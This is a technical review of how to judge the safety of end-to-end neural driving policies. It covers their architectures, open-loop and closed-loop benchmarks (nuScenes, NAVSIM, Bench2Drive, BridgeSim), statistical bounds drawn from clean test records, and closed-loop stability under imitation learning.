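# Judging the safety of end-to-end learned driving policies: stability, causality and robustness

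## What is being judged and what has to be shown

An end-to-end driving policy is a neural network that turns data from a vehicle's cameras and other sensors into a planned path or driving commands. Its developers train it as a whole, mostly on recordings of people driving, and write few explicit rules for how it should behave. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) dates the idea to 1988 and ALVINN, a small network that produced steering from a camera and a laser range finder. Carmakers and robotaxi operators now want such policies on public roads, so somebody has to decide whether each one is safe enough to release.

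The traditional design is a pipeline of separate modules. A perception module finds the lanes and other road users, a prediction module estimates where those road users will go, and a planning module picks a path. Each module has its own inputs, outputs and targets, which makes the pipeline comparatively easy to debug. But *VAD* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that the planning module never receives the original sensor data, so it cannot detect or correct a perception mistake. Engineers also tune object detection for average precision but planning for safety and comfort, so a better detection score does not necessarily improve driving. End-to-end training instead measures the error in the final plan and adjusts every part of the network to reduce it.

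### From a camera frame to a path

*SparseDrive* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail what happens between input and output in the research policy of the same name. The first layers turn the images from all the car's cameras into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that summarise what each region looks like. From these the network builds two lists. One holds the road users, each represented by a box with eleven numbers for position, size, heading and velocity, plus a feature vector, which is a longer string of learned numbers with no assigned meaning. The other holds lane dividers, road edges and crossings, each represented by a chain of points.

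The car has its own entry, which the network fills from the front camera's coarsest feature map because the cameras cannot see the car itself. The network then updates each entry using the other entries, the map and the entry's own stored past. It predicts several possible futures for every road user and several candidate paths for the car, and scores each one. A navigation command (left, right or straight on) narrows the candidate paths. A collision check gives a score of zero to any path that runs into another road user's predicted future, and the highest-scoring remaining path becomes the plan. A conventional controller can then convert the plan into steering and acceleration. The smaller version of SparseDrive runs at about nine frames a second.

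The collision check relies on the network's own predictions. If the perception stage misses a pedestrian, the check does not lower the score of a path that would hit her.

### Direct control, trained stages, and language

End-to-end driving policies take three broad forms, and SparseDrive belongs to the middle one. The oldest and simplest is direct control, in which the network maps images straight to steering or pedal commands. ALVINN worked this way, as did NVIDIA's PilotNet in 2016. This design has few intermediate stages that can fail, but also few that can be inspected. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the same command can have different consequences depending on the state of the vehicle.

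Planners with trained intermediate stages keep something like the old modules but train them together. UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, runs through tracking, mapping, motion forecasting and a forecast of which patches of ground will be occupied, and only then plans. Before the path leaves the system, an optimiser adjusts it:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau}\; \lambda_{\text{coord}}\lVert \tau-\hat\tau\rVert^2 + \lambda_{\text{obs}}\sum_t D(\tau_t,\hat O^t)$$

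Here $\hat\tau$ is the path the network proposed, $\hat O^t$ is the predicted occupancy at time $t$, and $D$ grows as a path gets closer to occupied ground. The first term favors paths near the proposal, the second favors paths away from obstacles, and the $\lambda$s set the balance between them.

VAD represents lanes and movements as vectors. Its three "planning constraints" penalize driving too close to other road users, too close to the road edge, or against the lane direction. The name could mislead a reviewer, because Jiang and colleagues apply these penalties only during training and nothing in the vehicle enforces the constraints.

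Vision-language-action models build on a network already trained on images and text. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes in video from several cameras, the car's recent motion and, optionally, a text instruction. It writes out reasons for a driving decision and plans a path of 64 points at ten per second, a little over six seconds ahead. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the path comes from a generator that starts with random noise and refines it into accelerations and curvatures, using the language model's internal state for the images, the motion history and the written reasons. The reasons are therefore only one of several influences on the path, and a sensible explanation doesn't establish that the car will do what it describes. NVIDIA used further training to match the path more closely to the reasons and reports a 37% gain in consistency, which suggests they did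 not match reliably before.

### How policies learn, and two ways to test them

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce what recorded expert drivers did. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, this is ordinary supervised learning. Given pairs of a situation $s$ and the expert's action $a$, training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\;\ell\big(\pi_\theta(s),a\big)$$

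where $\pi_\theta(s)$ is the policy's action and $\ell$ measures how far it lies from the expert's. The expression has no term for collisions and none for the expert's reasons. (Many planners add further terms; SparseDrive's cover detection, mapping, motion forecasting and depth.) According to *CausalDrive* (2026), the usual training target is also the driver's complete path, with no separate label for what the driver intended and what was personal style.

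The average covers situations that human driving produced. Once the policy drives, its own actions produce the situations, and some of them will be rare or absent in the recordings. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a policy trained on and those it meets. New cities, bad weather and replacement cameras cause it too. The recordings themselves can be unbalanced. nuScenes, a widely used public dataset, has 1,000 scenes of about 20 seconds each, or about five and a half hours of driving. *CausalVAD* (2026) warns that the dataset contains so much simple straight driving that a model can learn to go straight by default.

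Reinforcement learning can follow imitation. The policy acts, usually in simulation, and is rewarded or penalised for the consequences. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that a policy with this extra training had a lower collision rate and finished more scenarios than an end-to-end baseline, though the company ran the comparison itself, in its own simulated setting. A review of such a policy should also cover the reward, because Chen and colleagues caution that simple rewards for progress and avoiding collisions can encourage risky driving.

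Driving policies can be tested open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the policy receives a recorded drive and a program scores its plan, usually by distance from the path the human took, but the plan doesn't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, in simulation or on the road, the policy's actions affect what its sensors pick up next. Open-loop tests cost little to run and use real sensor data, but they penalize safe alternatives that the recorded driver didn't choose, such as merging a few seconds later.

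Ego status, which is the car's own speed, acceleration and recent motion, needs watching as an input in both training and testing. Because a car mostly keeps doing what it was doing a moment ago, ego status alone predicts the expert's next action well. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) shows that common designs use it both to build the network's overhead view of the scene and again in the planner. In VAD it is an optional planner input. Sun and colleagues kept the true speed out of SparseDrive's planner and had the network estimate it instead.

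Every test result holds for some set of conditions. The operational design domain is the developer's statement of the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to drive. Without one, it is unclear which conditions a result is supposed to cover.

### Why checking each part falls short

Engineers usually argue that a modular pipeline is safe by writing a requirement for each module, testing the module against it, and arguing that modules which pass will together make a safe vehicle. For example, the perception module might have to report every pedestrian within 60 metres at some minimum rate. This argument works because the planner uses nothing from the cameras except that report.

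An end-to-end policy breaks this link. SparseDrive's planner uses the feature vectors as well as the boxes, and Sun and colleagues also give it the front camera's feature map, partly so that obstacles the detector can't recognise can still influence the plan. The detector may therefore fail its requirement on a fallen tree while the car steers around it. It is worse when the detector meets its requirement but the car drives badly. Chen and colleagues found that most of the policies that output readable intermediate results, such as detected objects, use them only as training aids, with no explicit effect on the driving decision. A perfect object list from such a policy is therefore weak evidence about its driving. Joint training also makes it hard to say which component caused a failure, and retraining can change all of them at once. Formal verification can't yet fill the gap, as Guan and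 colleagues describe it as much less developed for these policies than benchmark testing.

Some checks do survive, and they differ by form.

| Form of policy | What a tester can still check | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Commands against physical and comfort limits | Where the commands will take the car, and what in the image prompted them |
| Planner with trained stages | Objects, lanes and forecasts against labelled data; the path against road edges, other road users and comfort limits | Whether the plan made use of the correct detections |
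| Vision-language-action model | The path, as above; the written reasons against the scene and against the path | Whether the reasons had any part in producing the path |

The planned path is probably the most useful of these, because a tester can examine it before the car moves. But checking one path provides little evidence about the paths the policy will plan later.

### The three claims

That leaves the behaviour of the whole policy. A release decision needs evidence for three claims about it:

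- Stability: when the policy drives, small errors and disturbances lead only to small, bounded deviations.
- Causality: the plan depends on the things that should determine it, and not on things that merely accompanied them in the training data.
- Robustness: driving stays stable and rightly caused across the whole stated range of conditions, faults and unfamiliar situations.

None of these follows from a good average score. A policy's plans might, for example, always point one degree too far to the left. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), each plan would be off by about 0.26 m after one second, 0.52 m after two and 0.79 m after three, or roughly half a metre on average. This would look fine in an open-loop table, where the larger SparseDrive averages 0.58 m. The error cannot build up in the test because each frame starts from where the human driver actually was. On the road, a car 1.9 m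 wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m to spare on each side. It would touch the line in about three seconds unless the policy steered back, and a policy that does steer back may have the same open-loop score as one that doesn't.

A policy fails on causality if the car doesn't yield to a person in front of it. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited 246 recorded scenes with a pedestrian nearby and compared how the plans of several policies changed. Where the pedestrian was on the planned path, they counted only 1.9% of the responses as genuine avoidance. The plans were open-loop, so the result doesn't show how many of the cars would have hit someone. But it does show that a safety score can be misleading. Some policies scored as safe simply because they planned to travel a short distance, and such a policy may have no recorded collisions even if it isn't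 responding to the pedestrian.

An average score can hide robustness failures when unusual routes make up a small share of the test. For example, a policy might complete 95% of ordinary routes but only 20% of those where something unfamiliar, such as an overturned trailer, blocks the lane. In a test of 990 ordinary routes and 10 unusual ones, it would still score just over 94%. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) cites earlier studies in which competence on familiar routes did not carry over to rare ones, and attributes this to reliance on statistical patterns instead of basic traffic facts.

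### With a driver and without one

What a developer must show to support these claims depends on who is there to catch a failure. In driver assistance, a human supervises and must be ready to take over, so the policy and the driver have to be judged together. The developer has to show both that the policy's failures are rare enough and that an ordinary driver will notice them in time. An attentive driver might well correct the three-second drift above. A failure to slow for a pedestrian is harder to catch, because the only warning is that the car doesn't brake.

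A driverless vehicle has no supervisor, so it has to handle every failure inside its operational design domain by itself, if necessary by stopping somewhere safe. It also has to recognise when it is about to leave that domain. Evidence for the supervised claim doesn't transfer, because a supervised record can be clean even if drivers had to correct the system's mistakes. Either claim belongs in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

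Companies are pursuing both uses. Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Waymo was selling driverless rides in about a dozen cities, using a system that combines end-to-end AI with rules and maps. Tesla had moved to an end-to-end model a few years earlier. Wayve, a London company that supplies its policy to carmakers, disputes that end-to-end AI needs to be combined with rules and maps. It had announced robotaxis built by Stellantis for Uber's network, and Nissan planned to put Wayve's system in a van in Japan by March 2028. Nissan's technology chief called the system the most advanced but also "difficult to peer into".

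Guan and colleagues left proprietary systems out of their survey when too few technical details were available to compare them. They warn that the public literature may underrepresent how companies validate safety and manage operational design domains. Most published tests are of research policies such as UniAD, VAD and SparseDrive, so an outside reviewer of a commercial system will usually have to get equivalent results from its developer.

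## What average driving scores establish

Most published evidence about end-to-end policies consists of scores averaged over a few hundred or a few thousand test scenes, and most of it comes from three benchmarks. The nuScenes benchmark compares the policy's plan with what the recorded driver did. NAVSIM simulates the plan for four seconds among recorded traffic. Bench2Drive has the policy drive whole routes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, where other road users react to it.

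### Distance from the recorded path

Papers that use nuScenes usually report two numbers for the three seconds ahead. The first is the average displacement error,

$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat p_t-p_t\rVert$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the planned position at step $t$, $p_t$ is where the human driver actually was, and $T$ is the number of steps. The second is the collision rate. A program places a box the size of the car at each planned position and counts how often it overlaps another road user's box at that moment in the recording.

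Neither number accounts for how other road users would react to the plan. If the policy plans to slow down, the recorded vehicle behind can drive straight through the planned box, though its real driver would have braked. The displacement error also treats all directions alike, so half a metre towards oncoming traffic counts the same as half a metre of extra distance behind a lorry. Papers also average this error differently. Some take the error at one, two and three seconds, while others take the mean over every half-second step up to each of those times, and both then average the three figures. For the earlier plan that points one degree too far left, the first method averages 0.26, 0.52 and 0.79 m to give 0.52 m, while the second averages 0.20, 0.33 and 0.46 m to give 0.33 m.

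A policy can achieve a low displacement error with very little information about the scene. Li and colleagues (2024) reported in *Is Ego Status All You Need* that a small network could match the best open-loop results on nuScenes using only the car's speed and acceleration. The network had no camera input, so it could not detect pedestrians. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar camera-free network in closed loop, in photorealistic reconstructions of nuScenes scenes. It completed 13.4% of the route on average and scored 6.5 out of 100. It still had the best result on the collision component of the score among the nine policies compared, presumably because it drove such a short distance.

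Camera-based policies can also have a low displacement error and drive poorly. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared displacement error with closed-loop scores in CARLA for seven policies. UniAD had the lowest error (0.73 m) but the second-worst driving score (37.7 out of 100), while Hydra-NeXt had the best driving score (65.9) with an error of 0.92 m. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that a lower error always went with better driving. With only seven policies, a correlation that weak could easily be chance (p = 0.43).

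### NAVSIM: gates and a weighted average

NAVSIM does not compare the policy's plan with the human's path. *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as a middle ground between open-loop and closed-loop testing. The policy plans once from real sensor data, and a simulator moves the car along that plan while other road users move as they did in the recording. The test is still open-loop because the policy plans only once, although *CausalDrive*, for one, labels its NAVSIM results closed-loop.

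The score for each scene is

$$\text{PDMS}=NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,TTC+2\,C+5\,EP}{12}$$

$NC$ stands for no at-fault collision and $DAC$ for staying on drivable ground. Both are gates, normally 1 for a pass and 0 for a violation, and a 0 on either makes the whole score 0. The weighted average covers time to collision ($TTC$), comfort ($C$) and ego progress ($EP$), which is the distance covered relative to a safe maximum. A second version, EPDMS, adds gates for driving direction and traffic lights, and adds lane keeping and another comfort measure to the average. It also does not penalize a plan for breaking a rule that the human driver broke in the same scene.

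Both versions score inaction leniently. A stationary car that plans to stay put and causes no collision can get full marks for everything except progress. Its total would then be 7/12 (58%) in the first version and 11/16 (69%) in the second.

Among the results that Wang and colleagues collected, DriveSuprim has the highest first-version score, 93.5, and SparseDriveV2 the highest second-version score, 90.1. *CausalDrive* reports 91.2 and 89.5. Despite its high score, DriveSuprim has a collision component of 98.6, which means roughly one plan in 70 led to an at-fault collision within four seconds.

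In a *CausalDrive* experiment, a planner that received no direct information about surrounding road users still scored 78.7, against 88.1 for the baseline. Its collision component was 94.6, and only time to collision fell steeply, to 70.7. Evidently, a car in most of these scenes can ignore other road users for four seconds without hitting them.

The average also hides large differences between scenes. DiffusionDriveV2 scores 87.5 on the full test set but 72.4 on scenes where the human's path departed far from a simple route-following reference, such as unprotected turns and dense traffic. The earlier DiffusionDrive does slightly better on those scenes, at 73.7. The reference path is CausalDrive's own, so this choice of scenes may favour CausalDrive, which scores 82.3. More collisions explain only a little of DiffusionDriveV2's drop, since the collision component fell from 97.7 to 96.0. DiffusionDriveV2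 also left the drivable area more often, and one of its comfort components fell from 91.0 to 32.6.

Scores also depend on the scoring code. The original second-version code failed to apply the allowance for human rule-breaking, and it gives DiffusionDriveV2 a score of 65.3 on the difficult scenes. With the allowance applied, the same driving scores 72.4.

Some policies now also train on the score itself. CausalDrive generates several candidate paths, and a ranking network trained to predict each path's component scores on the benchmark picks the one with the highest predicted total. This raised its score on the benchmark's first version from 89.9 to 91.2. The test scenes are separate from the training scenes, so the gain isn't memorisation. But a policy that selects paths by the benchmark's formula will ignore whatever the formula leaves out when it chooses between them.

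*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), by Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, introduces a successor to NAVSIM that tests some of what a single plan can't show. It keeps the real recordings and adds synthetic camera views from places the car might have reached, so the policy also has to plan from positions the human driver never occupied. The views come from 3D Gaussian splatting, a technique that reconstructs a scene from photographs and renders it from new viewpoints. Because the views are generated before the test begins, the method takes less computation than full simulation, but the policy can't reach a situation that nobody prepared.

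### Whole routes in CARLA

Bench2Drive has 220 short routes covering 44 kinds of interaction. Its driving score is

$$\text{DS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}RC_i\prod_{j}p_{ij}$$

where $RC_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completed and each $p_{ij}$ is a penalty for one infraction. A collision with a pedestrian multiplies the route's score by 0.50, a collision with a vehicle by 0.60 and a red-light violation by 0.70. The success rate is stricter, as it counts only routes that the car finished without any infraction.

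Under the driving score's penalties, a car that hits a pedestrian but finishes its route scores 50, one point more than a car that finishes after running two red lights. The driving score is therefore a poor measure of harm, and an assessor should read it alongside the success rate. Of the 15 policies on Wang and colleagues' list, SparseDriveV2 has the best driving score, 89.15, with a success rate of 70%. It therefore failed on 66 of the 220 routes, and those failures must have averaged about 64 points each, close to the score for a finished route with one vehicle collision. DiffRefiner has the best success rate, 71.4%, with a driving score of 87.10. The list leaves out policies such as LEAD whose developers used different configurations for the two benchmarks.

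Wang and colleagues report that scores vary by about five points between runs of the same policy, and most published scores come from a single run. The two-point difference between SparseDriveV2 and DiffRefiner is therefore little evidence that one drives better than the other. The testing protocol can change a score by more than the variation between runs. Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under rules that penalise slow driving within the score and 73.86 under rules that report speed separately and allow more time.

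What Bench2Drive gains in interaction it loses in realism. The images come from a game engine, and the other drivers are programs.

For eight policies with results on both benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the first-version NAVSIM score and the Bench2Drive driving score. Displacement error was a much weaker predictor. Among the NAVSIM components, ego progress had a correlation of 0.83. Collision avoidance had a correlation of only 0.45, partly because all eight policies scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it.

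SafeDrive had the best collision, drivable-area and time-to-collision scores of the eight policies, yet came fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overcautious driving, which incurs penalties for slowness. Their data don't support this explanation very well. The comparison uses the protocol that leaves speed infractions out of the driving score, and SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both beat it in CARLA. The reason for its lower rank therefore remains unclear. The eight policies also differ in sensors, network size and training data, so the 0.90 may not hold for a ninth.

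### How much survives in closed loop

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the most direct recent measurement in *BridgeSim*, running existing policies in one common simulator. They converted 421 scenes from NAVSIM's difficult NavHard set, gave every policy matching camera positions and the same steering and speed controllers, and let it drive for eight seconds, replanning every half second. In the main test, the other road users followed their recorded movements. The score is the share of the route completed multiplied by the average, over all frames, of the second-version NAVSIM score without its progress term. They also call this a driving score, but it isn't comparable with Bench2Drive's.

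| Driver | NAVSIM score (first version) | BridgeSim driving score | Route completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, from the recording | — | 91.1 | 98.9 |
| openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance policy | — | 64.8 | 82.2 |
| RAP | — | 52.1 | 70.7 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 | 43.3 | 61.3 |
| TransFuser | 84.0 | 41.5 | 61.3 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | — | 37.8 | 59.7 |
| UniAD (trained on Bench2Drive) | — | 31.0 | 55.3 |
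| DiffusionDriveV2 | 91.2 | 29.8 | 45.9 |
| VAD (trained on Bench2Drive) | — | 26.3 | 46.8 |

DiffusionDriveV2 adds reinforcement learning to DiffusionDrive, with an open-loop score as the reward. The extra training raised its NAVSIM score by three points, but it scored 13 points lower than the original in closed loop. DiffusionDriveV2 also scored lower when the other vehicles reacted to the car (31.9 against 45.3) and when some of them behaved adversarially (28.2 against 38.7). Zhao and colleagues also varied the length of the simulated drive from 4 to 16 seconds. The correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores fell quickly once the drive was longer than the four seconds that the policies plan ahead.

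BridgeSim redraws the camera images, so they differ from the ones the policies had trained on. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect by changing only the images while the car stayed on its recorded path. Displacement error rose sharply, and a learned correction to the network's features recovered much of the loss. The table shows the policies without that correction, so some of the low scores will reflect unfamiliar images as well as poor driving, especially for UniAD and VAD, which had trained on CARLA's graphics.

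With the image correction and a new way of choosing among candidate paths, RAP's score rises from 52.1 to 80.9. This suggests that its candidates often included a good path that its scorer didn't select. But the new method chooses paths using the components of the benchmark score, and it assumes an accurate map and known speeds for the surrounding vehicles. One comfort component of RAP's score falls from 92.8 to 46.2.

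Lin and colleagues used better images. They found that three policies had nearly the same open-loop error on reconstructed nuScenes scenes as on the original recordings. In closed loop, UniAD still scored only 19.4, VAD 31.9 and LTF 46.7, so image quality is less likely to explain most of the gap. However, the check covered views from the recorded path, and a reconstruction becomes less reliable as the car leaves that path. Zhao and colleagues show that the same simulation software produces blurred patches around moving vehicles, and policies can mistake these patches for obstacles.

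Both sets of results are good evidence that a high open-loop score doesn't carry over to closed-loop testing. How much of this drop in performance would appear on a real road is still unknown.

### What the average leaves out

A closed-loop score is still an average, with a problem that better simulation can't fix. Suppose a policy completes 98% of trips in clear weather and 60% in heavy rain, and 2% of trips take place in heavy rain. Its average is

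$$0.98\times0.98+0.02\times0.60=0.9724$$

or 97.2%. Heavy rain accounts for 2% of the trips and 29% of the failures. A rival that completed 97% of trips in either weather would rank lower, at 97.0%, though most people would rather be in it during a storm. The average also depends on the climate. In a city with heavy rain on a fifth of trips, the first policy would complete only 90.4%.

The number of trials in each condition matters more than the total, so running more trips in the same proportions is a slow way to discover the problem. A thousand trips would include about 20 in heavy rain, enough to estimate the success rate there to within about 21 percentage points either way. Deliberately running 200 trips in heavy rain would narrow that margin to seven points.

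### What a clean record permits

Sometimes a test records no failures at all. The average is then 100%, and what matters is how high the true failure rate could still be. Let $p$ be the probability of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of $n$ clean ones in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

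$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.0$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is approximately $-p$, which gives

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a hundred clean simulator runs show with 95% confidence that the policy fails in fewer than about 3% of such runs. Ten thousand clean runs lower the bound to 0.03%, or one failure in about 3,300 runs. BridgeSim's runs last eight seconds, so 10,000 of them amount to 22 hours of driving, and the bound is one failure every 7.4 hours. For the same reason, claims about rare crashes need many road miles. A single failure among the 10,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.047%.

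The derivation multiplies the same probability $n$ times, which is valid only if the results are independent. Simulator runs rarely meet that condition. A developer might produce 10,000 runs by taking 100 scenes and varying the speeds and lighting of each one 100 times. If all versions of a scene pass or fail together, there are only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3% again. For cases in between, a common approximation divides $n$ by $1+(m-1)r$, where $m$ is the number of versions per scene and $r$ is the correlation between their results. With $r$ at 0.1, the 10,000 runs are equivalent to about 917 independent ones, and the bound is 0.33%, about eleven times what it would be if all the runs were independent.

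Repairs cause a similar problem. If a developer fixes each failure and repeats the same scenes until all of them pass, the passing results show that the fixes worked on those scenes, but they no longer bound the failure rate on other scenes.

In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) checked a small policy on 71,108 short stretches of driving. These came from the same 448 recordings as the training data, so Kieto uses the result only to judge how well the network had fitted. The policy then drove for hours in CARLA without a collision, which Kieto classes as observed rather than measured. It was alone on the road, so no amount of such driving could bound the rate of collisions with other vehicles.

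### What benchmarks are good for, and what to ask

Benchmarks are still useful. Open-loop tests produce nearly the same result every time and run orders of magnitude faster than closed-loop tests, which can take hours per policy in CARLA. A developer can run one after every change and learn the same day if something has broken. Open-loop results may also be more predictive across versions of a single design than across different designs. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo in which, within one family of networks, open-loop error and closed-loop failures both followed a regular curve as data and computing power increased.

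Benchmarks are most useful for rejecting policies. A policy that leaves the road in ordinary recorded scenes can be rejected without further testing, provided someone has checked that the simulator's images or controllers didn't cause the failure. A pass is much weaker evidence of safety. Yang and colleagues found that leaderboard rank did not predict how policies behaved near pedestrians. Unfamiliar obstacles also need separate tests, such as the Fail2Drive benchmark. Guan and colleagues conclude that displacement error alone is limited evidence of safe driving, and the closed-loop results suggest the same caution about NAVSIM scores.

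Before giving any score weight in a release decision, an assessor should ask the developer:

- Which exact network produced it? DriveSuprim scores 89.9 on NAVSIM with a small image network and 93.5 with a large one, under the same name. The score has to belong to the version that will go into the car.
- Which scoring code and protocol did the testers use, how many times did they run the test, and how far apart were the results?
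- Did the developer use the score, or any part of it, to train the policy or to choose between versions? If so, a different test should confirm the result.
- What do a stationary car, a network without cameras and a planner that ignores traffic score on the same test? Only the margin above them is evidence of skill.
- What are the component scores and the results for each condition in the operational design domain, with the number of independent scenes behind each?
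- What happened in every failed run? Thirty timeouts and thirty collisions can produce similar averages, and only the recordings will show which of them the policy is likely to repeat on the road.

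## Testing stability: do small errors stay small?

An open-loop score doesn't show whether a policy corrects a drift. To find out, a tester has to let the policy drive, push the car off its path and measure what happens next.

### How an error grows

If a policy steers slightly too little on a bend, the car runs a few centimetres wide of where a human driver would have been, and the next camera image differs a little from the training recordings. The policy has had less training on such images, so its next action is likely to be a little worse. That takes the car somewhere even less familiar, in a process engineers call compounding error.

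A simple recursion separates the new error at each step from what becomes of the old one:

$$e_{t+1}=a\,e_t+0.02\text{ m}$$

Here $e_t$ is the car's distance from its intended path and $a$ is the share of that distance left after the policy's correction. The policy also adds two centimetres of new error at every step. At ten steps a second, starting from zero, the deviation grows as follows:

| $a$ | After 1 s | After 3 s | After 10 s | Eventually |
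|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.13 m | 0.19 m | 0.20 m | 0.2 m |
| 0.99 | 0.19 m | 0.52 m | 1.27 m | 2 m |
| 1 | 0.20 m | 0.60 m | 2.0 m | no limit |
| 1.02 | 0.22 m | 0.81 m | 6.2 m | no limit |

With $a=0.9$ the policy removes a tenth of the deviation at each step, so the deviation settles at 0.2 m, where the policy removes the same two centimetres that each step adds. With $a=1.02$ the car is 6.2 m off its path after ten seconds. An open-loop test, where errors can't build up, would record an error of two centimetres for all four policies. Even in closed loop, their deviations differ by at most 9 cm after one second, so very short runs reveal little about stability.

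The policy with $a=0.99$ is mathematically stable, but a car with 0.8 m to spare on each side would still leave its lane. To stay inside it, $a$ must be no higher than 0.975. An assessor therefore has to know how large the final deviation is, not just that it has a limit.

The direction of the errors matters too. If each two-centimetre error were equally likely to go left or right, independently of the last, the typical deviation at $a=1$ would be about 0.2 m after ten seconds instead of 2 m. Displacement error does not record direction, so a developer should also report the average signed lateral error, in which errors to the left and right cancel.

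In a real policy, $a$ varies with the road, the speed and the distance from the path, and it probably rises where training examples are scarce. A policy might correct deviations of up to half a metre from the lane centre but amplify larger ones.

### Bounds for imitation learning

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the excess cost of behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the time horizon:

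$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

Let $J$ be the expected total cost of driving for $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $\pi^*$ be the expert, $\hat\pi$ the learned policy, and $\varepsilon$ the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's in a situation the expert would reach. At each step, the chance of a first mistake is at most $\varepsilon$. After that mistake, the car may be somewhere the expert never went, where training guarantees nothing, so every remaining step could cost 1. The possibility of a first mistake at each step therefore adds at most $T\varepsilon$ to the expected cost, and summing over all $T$ steps gives $J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$.

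The square matters because driving involves many decisions. Kieto points out that one minute at 20 decisions a second is 1,200 steps. With one mistake in 10,000 decisions, the bound on excess cost is 144. With one mistake in 1,200, the bound is 1,200, the highest possible cost, so it gives no information.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a training method with a better bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They called it DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, and tried it on tasks that included steering a car in a 3D racing game. The policy first trains on the expert's recordings and then drives. The expert goes through the situations it reached and gives the right action for each one. The developer adds these examples to the data, retrains the policy and repeats the cycle. After enough rounds, the excess cost grows roughly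 in proportion to $T$:

$$J(\hat\pi)\lesssim J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\varepsilon_L$$

Here $\varepsilon_L$ is the error rate in situations the learned policy reaches, and $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could always recover within half a second, $u$ would be 10 at Kieto's rate, and an error rate of one in 10,000 would add about 1.2 to the total instead of 144.

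This requires that the expert is available to label the new situations, the network can fit all the accumulated data, and mistakes are recoverable. A drift of 20 cm within a lane is recoverable, but if the policy pulls out in front of a lorry, even an expert may be unable to prevent a crash. In that case $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. The method also requires an unfinished policy to drive. A developer can do this in simulation, but *CCIL* (Guo, Jing and colleagues, 2023) describes it as impractical with real vehicles. Either way, an assessor should ask whether the training data included situations that resulted from the policy's own driving.

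### What stability means in symbols

Both bounds concern total cost. Control engineers have a more direct definition, input-to-state stability, which limits the deviation itself:

$$\lVert e_t\rVert\le\beta(\lVert e_0\rVert,t)+\gamma\big(\max_k\lVert w_k\rVert\big)$$

The first term depends on the starting deviation $e_0$ and fades with time. The second depends on the largest disturbance $w_k$ along the way, such as a gust of wind or a steering error, and is zero when there is none. Continuing disturbances can therefore cause only a limited deviation.

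This version needs a reference from which to measure $e_t$. An end-to-end policy chooses its own path, so the incremental form, which compares two runs of the same system, is often more useful. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, use a strong version in which differences shrink exponentially:

$$\lVert x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\rVert\le C\rho^t\lVert x_1-x'_1\rVert+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{t-k}\lVert u_k-u'_k\rVert$$

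The two runs start from $x_1$ and $x'_1$ and receive inputs $u_k$ and $u'_k$. $C$ is at least 1, and $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. If the inputs never differ by more than $w$, the sum can never exceed $Cw/(1-\rho)$. The earlier recursion fits this formula with $C=1$ and $\rho=a$. At $a=0.9$ it multiplies a constant disturbance by ten, which turns two centimetres into twenty, and at $a=0.99$ it multiplies it by a hundred. (The Causal Stability Index, despite its name, measures something else, namely reliance on irrelevant objects.)

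Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the vehicle and the learned policy together have this property, and the policy responds smoothly, the policy's driving is worse than the expert's by at most a fixed multiple of the training error, however long the drive. This bound does not follow if the vehicle is stable only when the human expert drives it.

### When a low training error says little

Steering is continuous, so a policy almost never reproduces the expert's angle exactly. If every difference counts as a mistake, $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 and the classic bounds are useless. Rounding the angle to fixed steps gives a usable $\varepsilon$, but Simchowitz and colleagues show that the rounding error can grow exponentially.

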